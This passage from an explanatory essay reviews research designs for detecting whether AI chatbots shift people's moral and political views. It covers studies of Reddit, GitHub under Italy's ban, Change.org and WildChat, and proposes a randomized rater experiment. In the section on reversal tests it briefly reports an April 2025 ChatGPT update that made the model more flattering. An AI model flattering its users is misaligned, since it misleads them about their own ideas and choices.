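Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about Reddit in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. They scored comments in its largest political forum by how often they used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress. After ChatGPT's release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. The average shift was large enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30% of their side. Wang and colleagues report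 that they tested other explanations, including the midterm elections, and that none accounted for the shift.

The two results can both be true, since people on one side may use more partisan phrases without their comments becoming more alike overall. Besides the timing, Wang and colleagues found that the shift was concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed the most signs of AI writing, and that comments that seemed AI-assisted tended to echo the post they were answering. These findings make AI a more plausible cause of the change in what people posted, but someone who has a chatbot write a reply may post a more partisan comment without becoming more partisan.

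### Why an index of releases is nearly a count of years

If more and better models have more influence, a researcher might replace the single release date with an index that rises with each model release. The first version of Liu's paper used an index that added up seven releases with weights chosen by hand. This index seemed to explain the conservative trend better than a single date did.

Such an index never falls. If companies released one equally important model every year, the index would be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is just a count of years. It would correlate perfectly with anything that rises steadily, even if that thing had nothing to do with AI. Uneven gaps and weights make the steps less regular, but the index still climbs. In Liu's data, a smooth curve based only on the date accounted for 95% of the variation in the index.

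To test whether the actual release dates mattered, Liu built 1,000 fake indices with the same steps in randomly chosen months. Of these, 22% fitted the corrected conservative series at least as well as the real index did. If the release dates had carried much information, very few of the fake indices should have fitted that well.

An index of releases would correlate with any steadily rising moral attitude, whether or not AI had affected it. To support the claim that AI influenced the attitude, the researcher would need to find that acceptance rose faster just after releases than at other times, or that it moved in different directions when models took different positions.

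### What people ask when a model changes

Qiu and colleagues, whose mathematical model of double counting appeared earlier, also looked for sudden changes when users received a new version of an AI model. They used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over about a year. The conversations took place on a website other than OpenAI's own, and that site switched from one model version to the next on known dates.

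The researchers used an AI model to list the concepts in people's messages and pick out the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They arranged all the concepts in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and scored diversity from 0 (everyone raises the same concept) to 1 (the concepts are unrelated). They checked whether the trend in diversity changed slope at each switch. Most other influences on what people write change gradually, so a sharp change in slope on that date would suggest that the switch contributed to it.

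On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three testable switches. On other measures, two of the switches still showed clear downward turns. At the third, to a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, the turn was statistically significant on only two of six measures, and one measure pointed the other way. Over the whole period, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5.

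A change in who was using the site could also affect the trend, so Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users and compared each person with themselves over time. Diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the declines were significant. The researchers call their evidence "early-stage" and say they do not know why the declines occurred.

This is weak evidence about moral judgment because the scores record which subjects people raised, not what they thought about them. If more people asked about abortion after a switch, diversity could fall even if nobody's view had changed. People may also ask a more capable model different questions. The test used only the dates of the switches, so it did not check whether the new version took a different moral position or whether people moved towards it.

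### When a ban does not remove access

Dates are more informative when some people have access to AI and others do not. A national ban creates this difference, because people in similar countries keep their access. For example, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block late that month.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the ban's effect on programmers by comparing public activity in Italy with activity in Austria, France and Spain on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days after the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy became about 10% more likely to record any output. Experienced programmers' overall output hardly changed.

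An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), reported that output fell by about 50%. That figure counted only public releases of finished software, and it came from a smaller sample of users who listed an employer or other organisation. The same ban therefore appeared to harm output on one measure and help it on another. Researchers studying moral views would have just as much freedom in choosing questions and groups, so they should make those choices before they see the results.

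Many Italians also bypassed the ban. Searches for virtual private networks and use of the Tor network, both of which hide a user's location, jumped in the days after it began. Such workarounds would make any effect of the ban on moral opinion very hard to detect. Suppose 10% of a country's people consult a chatbot on a moral question in a normal month, the ban cuts this to 6%, and each consultation moves a person's view by three points. The ban would then change the national average by 0.12 points (0.04 × 3).

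Even a perfectly enforced ban might change people's moral views little in a month, because it can prevent new influence but does not undo past influence. A programmer loses ChatGPT's help the day it is banned, but someone who took a moral view from it in March can still hold that view in April. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, part of the chatbots' effect remained two weeks later.

Legal access can be a misleading measure of exposure, because AI use can be higher where it is prohibited. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, estimated how often scientists used ChatGPT to write the summaries of new papers, based on words typical of its writing. By August 2023 the estimate was about 22% for papers from China, where ChatGPT was prohibited, and 11% for papers from countries where it was legal. There had been no significant difference in the first ten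 weeks after its release.

Scientists in China may have had more reason to use ChatGPT, since they often publish in a second language. But the gap remained when Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. People in restricted countries could buy accounts and foreign phone numbers online, and scientists may be better than most people at finding such workarounds. The estimates would be wrong if people in different countries used ChatGPT for different tasks.

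A researcher who treated China as the unexposed group could therefore get the direction of influence wrong. If use for moral advice followed the same pattern and moved each user three points towards ChatGPT's view, the average would move by 0.66 points in China and 0.33 in the countries with legal access. Subtracting China's change from the change in the other countries would give −0.33, which would wrongly suggest that ChatGPT had moved people away from its view.

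### Access in stages

A gradual launch can give a better comparison. The petition website Change.org added an AI writing tool in 2023. People in the United States, Great Britain and Canada got full access eleven weeks before people in Australia, where the site had previously worked in much the same way. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used Australia as the comparison group.

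Access to the tool depended on the company's schedule rather than on people's own interest in AI. Petitions in Australia and the other countries had followed parallel trends before the tool arrived. The typical petition became about 54 words (49%) longer with access to the tool. Average similarity between petitions rose by 23%, but petitions were no more likely to attract comments or signatures. Some of the extra similarity may come from the added length, and a placebo like the one Liu and Shu used would show how much.

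A change in who wrote petitions does not seem to explain the results. Corpus and colleagues looked at people who wrote two petitions. The second was about 39% longer than the first when the writer had access to the tool only for the second, compared with about 6% longer when the writer had access for neither.

Corpus and colleagues compared petitions by whether people had access to the tool and not by whether they used it, which also suits a study of moral opinion. People choose whether to use a tool, so comparing users with everyone else would bring back all the differences between them. A researcher can still estimate the effect on those who used it because they had access:

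*effect per user = effect of access ÷ increase in the share of people who use AI*

If access to an AI tool moves average opinion by one point and raises use by 50 percentage points, the effect per user is two points. This assumes that access affects people only by leading them to use the tool. The assumption would fail if users passed the tool's views on to their friends.

The petitions would be poor evidence of moral change. People come to Change.org with a cause already in mind, and because the tool wrote the words, a petition may contain moral claims that the petitioner never considered. To test whether the tool changed anyone's judgment, a researcher would have to ask people in Australia and the other countries the same moral questions before the launch and again before Australia got access. Eleven weeks would be long enough to detect a quick effect but not one that built up over years.

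### Users and non-users

Researchers who cannot find a ban or a staged launch may instead compare chatbot users with non-users. In the survey that Gottfried and colleagues describe, 66% of US adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 or over. Use was also higher among people with upper incomes (66%) than lower incomes (41%).

These differences can look like AI influence. In Gallup's poll, 81% of adults under 35 and 48% of those aged 55 or over found gay or lesbian relations acceptable. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of people from each age group, and 66% of the younger people and 30% of the older people use chatbots. Even if chatbots have no effect, about 71% of users will find gay or lesbian relations acceptable, compared with about 59% of non-users.

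Adjusting for age would remove this 12-point gap, but users differ from non-users in other ways too. Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues surveyed 12,224 US residents in two waves a year apart for *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions* (2026). Users were more likely to have a college education, lean Democratic and be open to new experiences. The gaps in use were not closing, and many seemed to be widening. Openness is especially hard to adjust for because opinion polls usually don't record it.

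Survey results differ on some of these gaps. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use chatbots. Imagining the Digital Future's *Close Encounters of the AI Kind* (2025) reports very small differences by income and education. The surveys took place at different times and may have counted different things as use. A study of moral views therefore needs to measure these traits in its own participants rather than rely on figures from another survey.

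Following the same users and non-users over time removes differences that were there at the start, but not differences in how fast their views were already changing. For example, before chatbots existed, opinion might have been shifting by three points a year among young graduates and by one point a year among retired people. If the graduates are more likely to use chatbots, the difference between users and non-users would keep growing even if AI had no effect.

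People who don't use chatbots may still be exposed to AI. In the same Pew survey, 60% of US adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than the 49% who used chatbots. Non-users also hear from friends who use chatbots. If AI shifts non-users' moral judgments by two points and users' by three, comparing the groups gives an effect of one point instead of three.

### Frozen models and reversals

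If the gap between people's moral judgments and those of a frozen model narrows, people's judgments must have changed, because the model's cannot have. But a film, a campaign or the early holders of a spreading view may have changed them, so the comparison does not rule out a common cause.

A reversal test can help with the common cause. The researcher finds a question on which one company's model changes its position and another company's does not, then checks whether the first model's users follow the change. In this invented example, both models begin by usually calling an act wrong, and then an update changes Model A:

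| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Model A's answers of "wrong" | 80% | 30% |
| Model A's users who say "wrong" | 60% | 56% |
| Model B's answers of "wrong" | 80% | 80% |
| Model B's users who say "wrong" | 60% | 62% |

Model A's users moved down four points while Model B's moved up two, so the estimated effect of the change is −6 points. A news event that affected everyone would have moved both groups in the same direction. To explain the result, a long-term trend would have had to reverse at the time of the update, and only among Model A's users. An index of releases could not reveal this effect, because it only rises.

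Several checks would make the result more convincing:

- The researcher should group people by the chatbot they used before the update. Otherwise, people who disliked Model A's new answers might switch to Model B and make the remaining users look persuaded.
- Model A's users should not have been moving towards the new position already. If they were, the company may have changed the model to suit them.
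- The researcher should include questions on which Model A kept its position. If its users' answers shifted just as much on those, the change in position was not the reason.

A failed reversal test would not prove that a model has no influence. People may keep a view they took from the old version, especially if they still accept the reasons it gave. Many people also use more than one chatbot, which would reduce the difference between the groups.

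A reversal test needs a clear and lasting change in an AI's position on a question people often ask about. Past updates are poor candidates. ChatGPT used to take sides on the trolley problem and later stopped, but few people need advice on that question. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering, lasted only days. None of the studies described so far included a reversal test of moral judgments outside the laboratory.

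### A design for a pool of raters

A company that employs its own raters has an advantage over someone studying the public, because it can decide who gets AI advice at work. Suppose a company has 1,800 raters whose judgments have been moving closer to its model's. The following design would show how much of this comes from the model's advice:

1. The researcher writes a set of moral questions and never changes the wording. Each asks people to rate how wrong an act is from 0 to 100. The model will give advice on half of the questions and never mention the rest.
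2. Every rater answers all the questions before receiving any of this advice, and the researcher stores the answers.
3. The researcher randomly chooses 900 raters to work with the model's advice for six months. The other 900 do the same work without it.
4. The researcher freezes the version of the model that gives the advice and uses it throughout. The researcher also records the answers of the company's current model, which may change.
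5. Before the advice begins, the researcher writes down which answers should move, in which direction and by how much, along with how the analysis will work.
6. After six months, all the raters answer the questions again in a supervised room without access to a chatbot.

Suppose these are the average ratings on the questions that the model gave advice about:

| | Start | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
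| Raters with AI advice | 50 | 58 |
| Raters without AI advice | 50 | 55 |
| Frozen model | 70 | 70 |
| Current model | 70 | 68 |

The gap between the advised raters and the current model has fallen from 20 points to 10. Of that fall, two points come from the change in the company's model, five from whatever moved the raters who had no advice, and only three from the advice itself. An agreement score would have shown just the total fall.

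Each part of the design deals with a different rival explanation:

| Part of the design | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Clearer or easier questions raised agreement |
| Stored answers from the same raters | New raters replaced people who disagreed with the model |
| Random group without advice | News, wider moral trends, wavering or regression to the mean moved the raters |
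| Frozen model | The model moved towards the raters |
| Questions without advice | Working with AI changed how people answer any moral question |
| Predictions written in advance | The researcher searched many results for one that fitted |
| Supervised final answers | Raters submitted a chatbot's answers as their own |

Researchers who write down their predictions can still explore the data, as long as readers can tell which analyses came later. Corpus and colleagues, for instance, registered their main comparison in advance and stated that they later added the analysis of how similar the petitions were.

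Detecting small differences also requires many raters. If ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a researcher needs about 1,570 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference on one question. Adjusting for each person's first answer reduces this to about 890, if first and second answers correlate at 0.66. With the same adjustment, a pool of 40 raters, like the one OpenAI used in 2022, could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more. Averaging over many questions would help, but a small pool would still miss modest effects.

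Different kinds of people may drop out of the two groups, so the researcher should try to get final answers from everyone, including those who stopped following the advice. Raters in different groups should also work separately so that they don't pass on the model's judgments.

The hardest problem is that the group without advice is still exposed to AI. Lyu and colleagues could keep chatbots away from their comparison group while those participants judged a set of dilemmas, but nobody can do that for 900 people over six months. Some will use chatbots at home, and most will read AI-written text. The three-point difference is therefore only the effect of extra advice at work. AI could also have caused some of the five-point shift in both groups and influenced their starting average of 50.

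A researcher can avoid some of this by choosing a position that hardly anyone has encountered. If the model gives advice that no public chatbot gives, such as the one-day deadline for admitting to eavesdropping, neither group will have encountered that position before the study, even though both have used AI. The researcher could also give the two groups models that take opposite positions.

Qiu and colleagues suggest running such experiments in everyday life, using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers. This would show how people's views depend on the position their usual chatbot takes, but not what they would think without a chatbot, because everyone in the experiment would still be using one.

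No experiment that starts now can measure all the influence AI has had since 2022. Surveys from before ChatGPT's release recorded what people thought then, but they don't show what people would think today without AI.
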